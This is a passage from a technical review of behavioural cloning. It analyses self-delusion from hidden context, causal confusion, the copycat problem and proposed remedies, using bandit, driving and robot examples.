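More recordings shrink the difference between $\hat\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{cond}}$. The difference between $\pi_{\text{cond}}$ and $\pi_{\text{int}}$ stays at 13 percentage points because it does not depend on the size of the dataset. As the data grow, $\hat\pi$ estimates more precisely what an expert who had made these pulls would do next, but the learner has to choose what to do after making the pulls itself, without the expert's knowledge.

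Vuorio and colleagues trained their clone on half a million newly generated episodes of 100 pulls each, or 50 million expert decisions. *Shaking the foundations* makes the general point that the bias remains however expressive the model and however large the dataset. Even recordings of every possible sequence of pulls and outcomes would not remove it, because the hidden context would still influence how often each sequence occurs. Douglas and colleagues reach the same conclusion about predictive models trained on any kind of agent.

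A larger model can only bring $\hat\pi$ closer to $\pi_{\text{cond}}$, which the network in this experiment had already almost matched.

Testing on held-out recordings, the usual safeguard against bad training, can favor the wrong policy. On the expert's second pull, the conditional policy's log-loss is lower than the interventional policy's by about 0.07 on average, so an engineer who compared the two on held-out recordings would pick the conditional policy, which is the one that fails. Later in the episode the gap closes and the test can't separate the policies, because both identify the right arm from the expert's own histories.

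*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* proves that, with the log-loss, enough demonstrations make a clone as good as the expert, even over long episodes. The proof assumes realizability, which means that the set of policies the learner can choose from includes the expert's own. When the expert acts on something hidden from the learner, no rule based on the learner's history is the expert's policy, so the assumption fails and the proof does not apply.

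Treating the conditional policy as the expert does not restore the guarantee, even though a learner with memory can represent that policy and it describes the recordings perfectly. The proof also assumes that the same action in the same situation leads to the same outcomes whoever takes it, and the bandit violates this assumption. The expert's first pull succeeds 0.6 × 3/4 + 0.4 × 1/4 = 55% of the time, while the learner's succeeds 0.2 × 3/4 + 0.8 × 1/4 = 35% of the time. In the records available to the learner, these are the same pulls after the same empty history.

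Theorists file the failure of realizability under misspecification, a mismatch between what a learner can represent and what it is trying to learn. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) separates it from the errors due to limited samples and imperfect optimisation, and remarks that most earlier theory had avoided it. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, list privileged information among its causes. They write the error of a learned policy as

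$$\text{error} \;\le\; C \cdot (\text{error of the best policy available}) + (\text{an error that vanishes as data grow}),$$

where error means the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how much two probability distributions over whole episodes differ. More data removes only the last term. For behavioural cloning with the log-loss, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the multiplier $C$ can grow at least in proportion to the length of the episode, and that no training objective which simply adds up a loss for each step can avoid this growth in general.

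That result makes misspecification look worse, but it describes a different mechanism from latching. Rohatgi and colleagues consider a model too limited to represent its target, such as a policy without memory copying an expert with memory. A more capable model would reduce the error of the best available policy, and so lower the whole bound. In the bandit, the model could already represent its target, so extra capacity would not have reduced the error.

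### Why early mistakes keep their full cost

Swamy and colleagues derive general bounds on how far an imitator's reward can fall below the expert's. They consider tasks in which a long enough history identifies the hidden context, so a learner could catch up with the expert. They measure the average gap in reward per step as the episode becomes very long. A learner that makes mistakes for the first hundred steps but acts like the expert from then on has a gap of zero.

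The bounds depend on where one measures the learner's errors. Let $\epsilon_{\text{off}}(t)$ be its error at step $t$ on histories that the expert produced, and $\epsilon_{\text{on}}(t)$ its error at step $t$ on histories that the learner itself produced. Behavioural cloning controls only the off-policy error. Then

$$\text{gap} \le H\,\epsilon_{\text{on}}(\infty), \qquad \text{gap} \le \sum_{t}\left[\epsilon_{\text{off}}(t) + \delta_{\text{off}}(t)\right].$$

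Here $\epsilon_{\text{on}}(\infty)$ is the error that remains late in the episode, and $H$ is the expert's maximum loss when recovering from a single mistake. $\delta_{\text{off}}(t)$ represents the information about the context still missing from the history up to step $t$.

The on-policy bound contains no early errors because averaging over a long episode makes their effect negligible. The off-policy bound adds up the errors from every step. The recordings never show what follows a mistake, so this bound has to allow for a mistake that loses all later reward. Early in an episode of $T$ steps, such a mistake could lose about $T$ steps of reward. Dividing by $T$ gives an average loss of about one step's reward times the probability of the mistake, which does not shrink as episodes get longer.

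A bound only limits how bad the outcome can be, so Swamy and colleagues also construct a task in which the bad outcome happens. The learner walks along a cliff, and at step $t$ it has probability $1/(t+1)$ of taking the action that sends it over the edge. Its error shrinks towards zero, but if it falls, it earns nothing for the rest of the episode.

The published calculation wrongly adds up the expected loss from a fall at every step as if the learner could fall more than once, so the total grows without limit, although the average gap cannot exceed the reward for one step. The corrected calculation still supports the qualitative conclusion. The probability that the learner is still on the cliff after $t$ steps is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × $t/(t+1)$, which equals $1/(t+1)$. In an episode of 1,000 steps, the learner collects on average about 6.5 of the 1,000 available rewards, even though its error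 rate falls to 0.1% by the end.

A more important limitation is that the cliff task contains no hidden context. The learner fails because it can't climb back up, which is drift in its most severe form, so the example doesn't show that confounding has the same effect. The bandit does have hidden context, and a learner there can recover from any pull on the next step, so nothing resembles a cliff. With the expert wrong 20% of the time and the feedback misleading 30% of the time, the clone's errors on the expert's histories also die away quickly, because the odds of the right arm grow about tenfold with each recorded pull. Nearly all of its off-policy error therefore falls in the first few steps. Yet when the clone acts for itself, it pulls the right arm 20% of the time against the expert's 80%, and this 60-point gap persists from the first pull to the two-thousandth.

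### Robots that did worse with a memory

Swamy and colleagues then looked for the same effect in two simulated robots, each of which had to run at a target speed that changed from episode to episode. The expert knew the target. In the HalfCheetah task, which uses a two-legged robot, the learner saw only whether it was above or below the target speed. In the Ant task, which uses a four-legged robot, the learner saw the target only after the first 200 steps.

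For each robot, they trained two clones on 25 demonstrations of up to 1,000 steps. One clone saw only the current situation, and the other also saw the last few states and actions. Memory made the clone worse on both robots, though it should have helped, at least on HalfCheetah, where a few readings of "above" and "below" narrow down the target. Memory caused no such drop when they trained both kinds of network on-policy, with the expert labelling situations that the learner had reached. By the end of the episode, the network with memory predicted the expert's actions better than the one without.

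The theory predicts this pattern, but the experiment can't show that self-delusion alone caused it. Twenty-five demonstrations is a small dataset, so drift must have contributed, and the on-policy learners received extra data that would have reduced drift too. The Ant result is particularly hard to interpret. From about step 205 onwards, the learner could see the target, and its five-step memory held nothing from the period when the target was hidden. Any harm after that point must have come from early mistakes that the robot couldn't undo, or from some other problem with using the history.

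Vuorio and colleagues built a similar HalfCheetah task and two others, including a lunar lander whose left and right engine controls might be swapped, and generated unlimited expert episodes for them. A clone with memory still did much worse than an otherwise identical one that could see the hidden context. However, they had deliberately made the tasks noisy enough that the expert's actions revealed more about the context than the outcomes did.

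More recent work confirms that memory can hurt even when data are plentiful, but the proposed explanations differ. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (2026) trained policies on a continuous stream of new data, with and without a window of past states. The policies with a history fitted the data better but performed worse. The paper suggests that they may have learned to repeat the previous action, or that a larger input gives them more ways to encounter something unfamiliar. *MOON* (2026), a paper on robots that navigate by following verbal instructions, tested how the history affects a robot that has strayed from its route. Most of the harm remained when copies of the current camera image, or plain noise, replaced the history. Since copies and noise carry no record of earlier choices, self-delusion can't explain that part of the harm.

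Leaving out the history does not work in general, because some tasks are impossible without it. *BPP* (2026), which also studies why robots struggle to use their memory, tests its methods on seven tasks that all require memory.

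## When the learner mistakes a visible symptom for the expert's reason

A cloned policy can fail even when its inputs include everything the expert acted on. In causal confusion, the inputs also include things that merely accompany the expert's actions, and the recordings don't show which inputs the expert used.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gave the first systematic account of the problem and illustrates it with a brake light. A camera in a car films the road and the dashboard while a driver brakes for pedestrians. Whenever the driver brakes, a dashboard indicator lights up. A network trained on the full picture learns to brake when the light is on, and it fails on the road. An identical network trained with the dashboard covered has to learn to brake for pedestrians, and it drives well.

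### Why the light predicts braking

The brake light shows that the driver was braking a moment ago. The pedestrian who made the driver brake is usually still in the road, so the driver is usually still braking. The pedestrian is therefore a common cause of both the light and the continued braking.

Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, and the driver brakes for ten pedestrians, for 20 frames each. The light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking in the previous frame. The network always reads the light correctly, but it correctly detects whether there is a pedestrian in only 95% of frames, with errors that are independent from frame to frame. The best possible predictions are then as follows.

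| What the network has to go on | Probability that the driver brakes |
|---|---|
| Light on, pedestrian detected | 99.7% |
| Light on, no pedestrian detected | 50% |
| Light off, pedestrian detected | 19% |
| Light off, no pedestrian detected | 0.1% |
| Dashboard covered, pedestrian detected | 83% |
| Dashboard covered, no pedestrian detected | 1.3% |

The 19% matters most, because every stop begins with the light off. The light is off in 800 frames, and the driver brakes in only 10 of them, the first frame of each stop, so the odds of braking are 10 to 790. Detecting a pedestrian multiplies those odds by 19 (95% ÷ 5%). The odds become 190 to 790, which is a 19% probability of braking.

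Now let the car take the more probable action in each frame. With the full picture, it matches the driver in 98% of the recorded frames. With the dashboard covered, it matches the driver in 95%. But on the road, the car with the full picture never brakes, because the light starts off and only braking would turn it on. The car with the covered dashboard brakes in 95% of the frames that contain a pedestrian. (If the first car drew its actions at random from the probabilities in the table, it would start braking four or five frames late on average.)

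The recording does contain evidence that the light is not the driver's reason for braking. In the first frame of each stop, the driver brakes with the light off, and in the first frame after each stop, the driver has stopped braking with the light still on. If the network recognised pedestrians perfectly, a rule based on pedestrians would fit all 1,000 frames, while a rule based on the light would fail on those 20. Unlike the bias in the slot-machine task, causal confusion can therefore be removed by more recordings if they contain enough of these frames.

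Sometimes the demonstrations don't show which feature the expert was responding to. In *CIVIL*, Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) describe a robot that learns to pick up a cup that always stands beside a bowl. If the bowl is always 10 cm to the left of the cup, reaching for the cup and reaching 10 cm to the right of the bowl are the same movement. Both rules fit every demonstration perfectly, as does any weighted average of the two. Even a thousand more demonstrations with the same layout wouldn't show which rule the expert followed, but a few with the bowl somewhere else would.

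### Adding the previous action to the screen

De Haan and colleagues tested the effect by adding a misleading input. They used five standard tasks: MountainCar, in which a weak car must rock its way out of a valley; Hopper, a one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task they trained two clones with the same network design on the same demonstrations. One clone also received the previous action as input, either as an extra number or as a small symbol on the game screen. This was the expert's previous action in the demonstrations, but the clone's own once the clone was acting.

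Both clones reached near-zero error on held-out recordings. The ordinary clone's reward approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew. The clone that was also given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to do as well or never did. On Pong, it predicted the held-out actions better than the ordinary clone but earned less reward when it played.

Ranking the inputs by how well they predict the expert's action would not have exposed the misleading one, the previous action. On MountainCar, de Haan and colleagues measured how much information each input shares with the expert's action. The two inputs the expert used shared 0.38 and 0.71 bits, and the previous action ranked between them at 0.65 bits.

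A standard test for causes failed too. It measures how much information an input gives about the action once the previous situation and previous action are known. All three inputs scored below 0.03 bits, and the misleading one scored highest, at 0.027. That score can only be estimation error, because the misleading input is the previous action, which the test already holds fixed. The real causes also scored low because in MountainCar the current situation follows exactly from the previous situation and action, so it adds no new information.

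De Haan and colleagues cite driving results that Wang and colleagues published in 2019, from cars in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Cars given a history of their own positions predicted held-out driving better than cars without one (an error score of 0.83 against 0.99). But when they drove, they covered little more than half the distance and averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4. De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence that causal confusion is common in realistic driving. The results show that the history made the driving worse, but they don't show why. Self-delusion could also be the cause if a car uses its own past path as evidence. The number of collisions also varied nearly as much as its average (6.5 ± 5.7). De Haan and colleagues add that Codevilla and colleagues, also in 2019, confirmed causal confusion in realistic driving and proposed measures against one form of it.

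### Training a policy for every set of possible causes

Covering the dashboard works if an engineer knows that the light is the problem. If nobody knows, someone can switch the light on and off by hand while the driver is driving and see that it makes no difference to the braking. The learner needs $P(a \mid do(x))$, the expert's response when someone sets the inputs from outside, but the recordings give it only $P(a \mid x)$.

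De Haan and colleagues approximate this experiment in two steps. Each of $n$ inputs either is a cause of the expert's action or isn't, so there are $2^n$ candidate causal graphs. A list $G$ of ones and zeros records which inputs a candidate keeps. One network learns the policies for all the candidates:

$$\pi_G(x) = f(x \odot G,\; G),$$

where $x \odot G$ sets every excluded input to zero. Training draws $G$ at random, so the network learns to predict the expert's action from any subset of the inputs.

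The second step chooses among the candidates. In one version, the learner runs the policies in the environment and records the total reward for each episode. There are only 8 candidates when there are three inputs, but more than a billion when the inputs are the 30 numbers that summarise a Pong screen, which is too many to try one by one. The method gives each input a single weight for how much keeping it helps, fits the weights to the rewards so far, and uses them to pick the next candidate. In the other version, an expert says what to do in the situations where the candidates disagree most.

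On MountainCar and Hopper, running the policies identified the true causes and closed most of the gap to the ordinary clone within tens of episodes. A well-known alternative, which trains a policy to behave indistinguishably from the expert, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper. On Pong and UpNDown, the method matched a clone given the same 30- or 50-number summaries without the misleading symbol. Querying the expert worked on MountainCar and Hopper but not on the Atari games.

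The method needs inputs that each describe one thing. When de Haan and colleagues scrambled MountainCar's three inputs so that each became a mixture of all three, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with 30 trial episodes and from −140 to −165 with 20 expert queries. Choosing by reward also requires someone to score the episodes, which imitation is often meant to avoid.

*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that avoids both rewards and expert queries by controlling how each demonstration starts. Engineers place the system in a random starting state and let the expert take over. If the expert uses a feature of the image, something in the starting state should correlate both with that feature and with what the expert does next. An indicator of the previous action correlates with nothing in a random starting state,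 so the method masks it. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited demonstrations and under several assumptions about the system and the expert, the method almost surely never masks a feature that the expert uses. In simulations of a pole on a cart and a two-jointed arm, the masked policies did much better than plain clones. They did nearly as well as clones for which the researchers had covered the indicator by hand, although a gap remained on the arm.

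### Copying the last action

In most of these tests, experimenters deliberately displayed the previous action. A learner with a memory often doesn't need the display, because it can infer the previous action by comparing its last two observations. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call the resulting tendency to repeat that action the copycat problem.

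Wen and colleagues give the example of a car that waits at a red light and drives off when the light turns green. A policy that always repeats the previous action correctly predicts the driver's action in every recorded frame except the one in which the driver switches from brake to throttle. On a 100-frame recording, the policy is 99% accurate, but on the road it never sets off. Wen and colleagues expect this problem wherever the expert's actions change slowly and the learner can recover past actions from its observations.

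Wen and colleagues looked for this mistake in six simulated robots. The experts had full information, while the clones saw only the joint positions in the last two frames and had to work out velocities from them. The researchers then trained a separate network to predict each robot's next action from its previous nine. The clones were more predictable than the experts on all six tasks. The prediction error for the clone was about an eighth of the expert's on Hopper and about a fortieth on Humanoid. One clone of a walking robot kept its right knee extended until it fell over, and some HalfCheetah clones never moved.

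Their remedy removes the previous action from what the policy can use. An encoder $E$ turns the recent observations into features $e_t$, and a decoder $F$ predicts the next action $a_t$ from them. A third network, the adversary $D$, tries to recover the previous action $a_{t-1}$ from the features, while the encoder learns to prevent this:

$$\min_{E,F}\;\max_{D}\;\; \ell\big(F(e_t),\,a_t\big)\;-\;\alpha\,\ell\big(D(e_t,\,a_t),\,a_{t-1}\big)\;+\;\lambda R(e_t).$$

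Here $\ell$ is the prediction error, $R$ penalizes the amount of information in the features, and $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ set the balance. The adversary also receives the correct next action $a_t$, which already contains the information that the previous and next actions share, so training doesn't push the encoder to erase it. Without $a_t$, the encoder would have to erase everything about the previous action, including this shared information. When Wen and colleagues withheld $a_t$ from the adversary, the reward on Hopper fell from 1,086 to 322, but the reward on Walker2d barely changed.

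| Average reward | Clone, one frame | Clone, two frames | Two frames, with the remedy | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |

The second frame improved the plain clone on five of the six tasks because a single frame contains no velocities. An extra input can therefore help overall and still mislead the learner. An engineer who checked only whether memory improved the reward would have missed the problem on HalfCheetah.

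On Hopper, using the adversary without the information penalty increased the policy's error on held-out recordings tenfold, but also raised its reward from 293 to 683. This fits the explanation that much of the plain clone's accuracy came from copying.

The remedy, which uses only recordings, barely helped on Humanoid, and Wen and colleagues report that the improvement on tasks with camera images was not yet significant. Asking the expert about 1,000 situations did better on several tasks and raised the Walker2d score to 2,170.

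### Asking people what mattered

People usually know why they acted, and more recent methods collect some of that knowledge along with the demonstrations. For *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded where people looked during 1,160 minutes of play on 15 Atari games. During training, an extra loss term pushes the network to respond most strongly to the parts of the image the player was looking at, and the trained policy then runs without an eye tracker.

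Using gaze data raised scores over plain cloning by an average of 13.0% on the ordinary games and 27.1% on versions modified to display the previous action. (The 179% in the paper's abstract compares this gain with those of other methods.) OREO, a method that hides whole objects at random during training and uses no gaze data, also gained 13.0% on the ordinary games, but only 11.3% on the modified ones. So gaze was most useful where there was a known distraction.

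Even there, gaze recovered only part of the loss. On the game Qbert, displaying the previous action cut the plain clone's score from 8,646 to 3,597, and gaze raised it to 5,840. In a driving simulator, gaze improved the driving score by 8.2% on routes from the demonstrations and by 8.5% on new ones. The driving results are based on one trained model per method.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues note that they did not design the method for the copycat problem. Gaze can steer a network away from a symbol in the corner that nobody looks at. But if the network can infer the previous action from how the car ahead grows or shrinks between frames, gaze won't steer it away from that cue, because the driver is looking at the car.

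In CIVIL, people show the robot what matters by attaching small markers to the relevant objects and saying what they are doing while they demonstrate. The software blanks out the rest of each camera image and trains the policy on what remains. A second network then learns to extract the same features from the full image, so the trained robot needs neither markers nor speech.

In simulation, demonstrations showed a robot arm how to pick up a block that was always on the left or right of a table. After 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always succeeded when the block was in the middle, while the other methods succeeded less than 20% of the time.

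Dai and colleagues also tested whether adding markers and speech is worth the time. Ten people each had five minutes per method to teach a real robot to put a cup under a coffee machine. In that time they gave about 11 plain demonstrations, or about 9 with markers and speech. After training on seven minutes of data from each method, the robot succeeded more than 77% of the time with CIVIL and about 40% with plain cloning. The test was small, with nine arrangements of the objects and three training runs, and eight of the ten participants had worked with robots before.

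### Whether causal confusion and self-delusion are the same error

Ortega and colleagues call the two errors unrelated. This follows from their definition of self-delusion, which requires the expert to know something the learner doesn't. In the brake-light example, the driver has no such knowledge if the network sees pedestrians as well as the driver does.

Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, put both errors in one framework. They acknowledge that work on causal confusion implicitly assumes no hidden variables, but argue that one can still model the misleading correlation as the effect of a hidden confounder that influences both the earlier situations and the expert's current action. De Haan and colleagues' own diagram also contains a confounder, the previous situation and action, although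 the recordings include both. Whether to call it hidden depends partly on what one counts as the learner's input.

The two errors share a framework, but the simplest remedy for each fails on the other. If nothing is hidden, the conditional and interventional policies are the same, so switching to the interventional policy doesn't help a network that relies on the brake light. Removing the previous action, as Wen and colleagues do, would badly hurt the learner on the slot machines, where it has to remember which arm it pulled.

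The actions also repeat for different reasons. A driver's actions repeat because the road looks much the same from one frame to the next. The slot-machine expert's pulls are independent once the right arm is known, so one pull predicts the next only through the hidden context, and this produces latching.

In practice the errors occur together, as in the invented braking example above. Its network misjudges 5% of frames, so the driver's reason for braking is partly hidden from it. An unlit indicator is good evidence that the road is clear while a driver with better eyesight controls the brake, but once the network takes over, it shows only that the network hasn't braked. The network still treats it as evidence of the driver's judgement and lowers the probability of braking from 83% to 19%, which is self-delusion. A network that detected every pedestrian but still relied on the indicator would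 show causal confusion alone. The robots in Wen and colleagues' experiments also involve both errors, because their experts knew velocities and outside forces that the clones had to infer.

Based on their off-policy bound, Swamy and colleagues doubt that any remedy can carry a guarantee if the learner never interacts with the environment or the expert. A worst-case bound doesn't prove that such remedies fail, and Wen and colleagues' method improved on the plain two-frame clone in all six tasks, though they support it with measurements rather than a guarantee. Pfrommer and colleagues do have a guarantee, but it concerns which inputs to mask rather than how well the resulting policy acts, and it relies on control over the starting state. Shao and colleagues prove a performance bound for learning from recordings alone, but they assume that any noise hidden from the expert simply adds to the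 actions and is unrelated at steps far enough apart.

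## When the error does no harm

A clone that treats its own actions as the expert's can still act well. The conditional and interventional policies differ in one factor, the expert's probability of each past action, which doesn't always mislead the clone. Six conditions remove or limit the harm, though each has exceptions.

### The model only predicts

Suppose a device in a car predicts a human driver's next speed and sounds an alarm when the driver does something unexpected. The driver knows the forecast and chose every speed in the device's history, so those speeds are evidence about ice, and the device should condition on them. *Shaking the foundations* notes that such predictions improve quickly even if the model doesn't know at first which task the expert is performing.

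The device can simulate whole trips by drawing each speed and each skid from its own predictions and adding them to the history. By the chain rule of probability, the simulated trips follow the same distribution as the recorded ones. In the prize-or-frog problem, a model that simulates opening a box also simulates finding the prize, as in the records. The error arises only when the actions come from the model and the outcomes come from the real world.

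A predictor can end up in that mixture without anyone deciding that it should act. Suppose a driver who hasn't heard the forecast follows the predictions the device displays. If the display happens to show "slow", the driver slows down, and the device treats this as evidence that the driver knows about ice, just as it would wrongly treat its own speed as evidence if it were driving. *Shaking the foundations* describes a slower version, in which a language model's output ends up in the data for its next round of training and confirms its delusions.

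### Nothing is hidden

If the car receives the forecast too, its own speed can't change its belief about the ice, so the conditional and interventional policies are the same.

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* adds that behavioural cloning converges to the expert's policy when the learner sees every variable and has unlimited recordings that cover every situation. It therefore disputes the causal explanation of de Haan and colleagues' experiments. The recordings in those experiments include the supposed confounder, so the paper attributes the errors to limited data or too restrictive a class of policies.

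The paper's own experiments used standard benchmarks in which the learner sees everything. Each clone learned from 25 demonstrations, and the scores are averages over seven training runs.

| Average reward | Expert | Clone |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,554 | 3,258 |
| Walker2d | 5,496 | 5,349 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,487 | 4,605 |
| Ant | 4,186 | 3,353 |

On Hopper and Walker2d, these clones earned 92% and 97% of the expert's reward. Wen and colleagues' two-frame clones, which had to infer velocities, earned 16% and 24% on the same robots. The experts and the training differed, so the comparison is rough, but the missing velocity inputs probably explain much of the gap.

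When nothing is hidden from the learner, self-delusion goes away but causal confusion and drift remain. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* gives an example of the copycat problem in which a self-driving car with full visibility brakes once by mistake and then keeps braking. The paper also acknowledges that if a confounder is hidden, cloning does badly even with infinite data.

### Observations reveal the context early

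The learner may soon be able to infer a hidden context from its observations. *Shaking the foundations* points out that in many domains the observations are rich enough to identify the task, which brings the learner close to the case where nothing is hidden.

Suppose the car in the icy-road example has a sensor that reports whether there is ice before the first stretch and is right 99% of the time. On a clear road, the conditional policy then drives slowly on all of the first three stretches in 1.0% of trips, down from 14%. The interventional policy does so in 0.8% of trips, down from 1.5%. In most of the remaining cases, the sensor was wrong.

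The sensor helps in two ways. First, its reading changes the odds of ice by a factor of 99 before the car acts, while a slow stretch without a skid changes them by a factor of only about 8. Second, a car that already assigns a high probability to a clear road mostly drives fast, so wrongly treating its own speed as evidence usually strengthens a correct belief.

*Shaking the foundations* concludes that where observations are informative enough, one can reasonably assume the effect of self-delusion to be negligible. This assumption is not a measured result, and it can fail if what the learner observes depends on what it does. In the icy-road example, cars skid only on ice. A car that wrongly believes the road is clear drives fast until it skids, after 3.6 stretches on average, and then knows about the ice. A car that wrongly believes the road is icy drives slowly and doesn't correct its mistake,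 because a smooth ride is too weak as evidence to offset what the car infers from its own speed.

Vuorio and colleagues warn of a related case where the context always affects the expert's behaviour but affects outcomes only in some situations. If ice matters only on bends but drivers slow down for it everywhere, a car on a long straight road gets plenty of false evidence about ice from its own speed and no real evidence from the surface.

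### Outcomes outweigh actions

Even if nothing reveals the context at once, the feedback may be strong enough to correct a wrong belief. In the slot-machine task, $\Delta$ is the average change per step in the log-odds of a wrong arm against the right one, once the learner is nearly certain of the wrong arm. Suppose there are five arms, the expert pulls a wrong arm half the time, and the feedback misleads 5% of the time. The learner still misreads each of its own pulls of the wrong arm as four-to-one evidence for that arm, so its pulls add 0.375 × ln 4 = 0.52 per step on average. But each failure is nineteen-to-one evidence against the arm, and the feedback subtracts 0.625 × 0.9 × ln 19 = 1.66. So $\Delta$ is about −1.1, and odds of a thousand to one in favour of the wrong arm fall to even in about six steps.

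The formula gives an exact boundary between recovery and latching. Consider only the expert's pulls of the right arm and of one particular wrong arm. The wrong arm's share of these pulls is

$$r = \frac{e}{e + (K-1)(1-e)},$$

where $e$ is the expert's error rate and $K$ the number of arms. With this definition, $\Delta$ is proportional to

$$(1-2r)\ln\frac{1-r}{r} \;-\; (1-2o)\ln\frac{1-o}{o},$$

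where $o$ is the probability that the feedback misleads. Both terms have the same form, and the function $(1-2x)\ln\frac{1-x}{x}$ falls steadily as $x$ rises from 0 to 1/2. So for $r$ and $o$ below 1/2, $\Delta$ is negative exactly when $o < r$. The learner leaves the wrong arm if the feedback separates the two arms more reliably than the expert's pulls do.

| Expert pulls a wrong arm | Highest tolerable feedback error, 5 arms | Highest tolerable feedback error, 100 arms |
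|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 5.9% | 0.3% |
| 40% | 14% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 20% | 1.0% |
| 60% | 27% | 1.5% |

The limit is much lower with 100 arms because each expert choice reveals more information, so the learner mistakenly infers more from its own choices.

Swamy and colleagues mapped where cloning succeeds by running the five-arm task over a grid of values for $e$ and $o$. The learner that ignored its own pulls as evidence matched the expert everywhere except at $o$ = 0.5, where the feedback contains no information. The learner that counted its own pulls succeeded in some regions of the map and failed in others, with sharp boundaries between them. The formula explains the sharpness. With an expert error of 40%, raising the feedback error from 13% to 16% changes $\Delta$ from −0.09 to +0.11. Either value is small for a single step, but over 2,000 steps the first lets a wrong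 belief die out and the second tends to entrench it. (Just past the boundary, some runs will still reach the right arm by luck. The occasional forced pulls of other arms in these experiments also move the boundary slightly in the learner's favour.)

Swamy and colleagues conclude that the effect is hard to predict or guard against because it is so sensitive to the parameters. The table shows that it is easy to predict in the bandit. It is harder to predict in real tasks because nobody knows $e$ and $o$, and few tasks have just two such parameters.

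The map also shows that, surprisingly, cloning succeeds over a wider range of feedback errors when the expert makes more mistakes. The table shows the same trend. This happens because an error-prone expert's choices reveal less about the right arm, so the learner has less to misread. If the feedback misleads 10% of the time, a clone of an expert with a 40% error rate eventually pulls the right arm on 60% of steps, while a clone of an expert with a 20% error rate can stay on a wrong arm indefinitely.

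Part of the map may overstate this effect. According to Swamy and colleagues' appendix, a learner passed if it pulled the right arm with probability at least $e$ − 0.12. This should presumably be (1 − $e$) − 0.12, or 12 points below the expert's accuracy. If so, a learner that picks an arm at random and keeps pulling it, which is right 20% of the time on average, passes whenever the expert's error rate is 68% or more. At lower error rates the effect doesn't depend on the pass mark. "Safer" also means only that the clone matches its expert, which is still poor performance if the expert is wrong half the time.

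Vuorio and colleagues varied the same two sources of noise, with the expert ranging from perfect to pulling at random and the feedback from perfect to useless. The conditional policy matched the expert only where the expert's randomness outweighed the environment's, which is the boundary given above.

### The hidden variable affects only the expert

Sometimes an imitator is right to count its own actions as evidence. Suppose drivers pass an obstacle on the left or the right on a whim. The whim is hidden and affects every steering movement until the car is past the obstacle, but it does not affect how the car or the road responds. Vuorio and colleagues distinguish this case from their own, in which the hidden variable affects both the expert and the environment.

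Cloning with a memory then reproduces the expert's behaviour exactly. The following proof is not taken from any of the papers discussed here, but it needs only the formulas for the two kinds of episode. Since the environment doesn't depend on $w$, its factors come out of the sum over whims, and an expert's episode $\tau$ of $n$ steps has probability

$$P_E(\tau) = \Big[p(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{n} T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\Big]\, M_n, \qquad M_t = \sum_w p(w)\prod_{i=1}^{t}\pi_E(a_i\mid s_i,w).$$

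$M_t$ is the probability, averaged over whims, that the expert takes the first $t$ actions in the situations where they occurred, and $M_0 = 1$. The environment's factors also cancel in the conditional posterior, which leaves

$$\pi_{\text{cond}}(a_t\mid h_t) = \sum_w \pi_E(a_t\mid s_t,w)\,\frac{p(w)\prod_{i<t}\pi_E(a_i\mid s_i,w)}{M_{t-1}} = \frac{M_t}{M_{t-1}}.$$

When the learner acts, the probability of its episode is the same bracket multiplied by the product of these ratios. In that product, each numerator cancels the next denominator:

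$$\frac{M_1}{M_0}\cdot\frac{M_2}{M_1}\cdots\frac{M_n}{M_{n-1}} = M_n.$$

So every episode is equally likely under the learner and the expert. The proof fails if $T$ depends on $w$, as it does with ice, because the environment's factors must then stay inside the sum.

The interventional policy does worse here. It learns only from outcomes, which contain no information about the whim, so it gives each side probability 1/2 while both routes are open. Over ten steering choices it would keep to one side only 0.2% of the time, and the rest of the time it would switch sides in front of the obstacle. The conditional policy picks a side at random and then stays with it, which looks like latching but matches what the drivers did.

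Dithering is a well-known problem in robotics. In *Diffusion Policy* (2023), a robot has to push a T-shaped block to a target and can go round the block on either side. If it draws each action separately, successive actions may belong to different routes, and the arm jitters between them. *Diffusion Policy* avoids this by predicting a sequence of actions at once, although longer sequences make the robot slower to react. *Bidirectional Decoding* (2024) samples several sequences and considers past decisions when choosing among them, but its analysis covers only policies with a short memory. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses dithering as a warning sign. It adds up the statistical distances between a policy's successive predictions, and the total grows faster in runs that fail. This measure would probably not detect a latched policy, because such a policy is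 very consistent.

The proof assumes exact probabilities, but a trained network's may be far from exact. Demonstrators sometimes pause, which leaves runs of identical actions in the recordings. An exact clone would pause for as long as people do and then move on, but *Diffusion Policy* reports that a cloned network with a memory often got stuck on a real robot when such pauses stayed in the data.

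A more basic limit is that a clone can behave like the expert and still fail. Suppose a taxi driver knows whether the passenger wants the station or the airport, and the destination affects nothing that the car's sensors record. A clone reproduces the drivers' routes in the right proportions and drives steadily to one of the two places, but often the wrong one. Ignoring its own past actions wouldn't help, since nothing it observes depends on the destination. If the passenger protests, the destination has affected an observation, so the proof no longer applies. The clone may then give the protest too little weight because it treats its own route as evidence of where the passenger wants to go.

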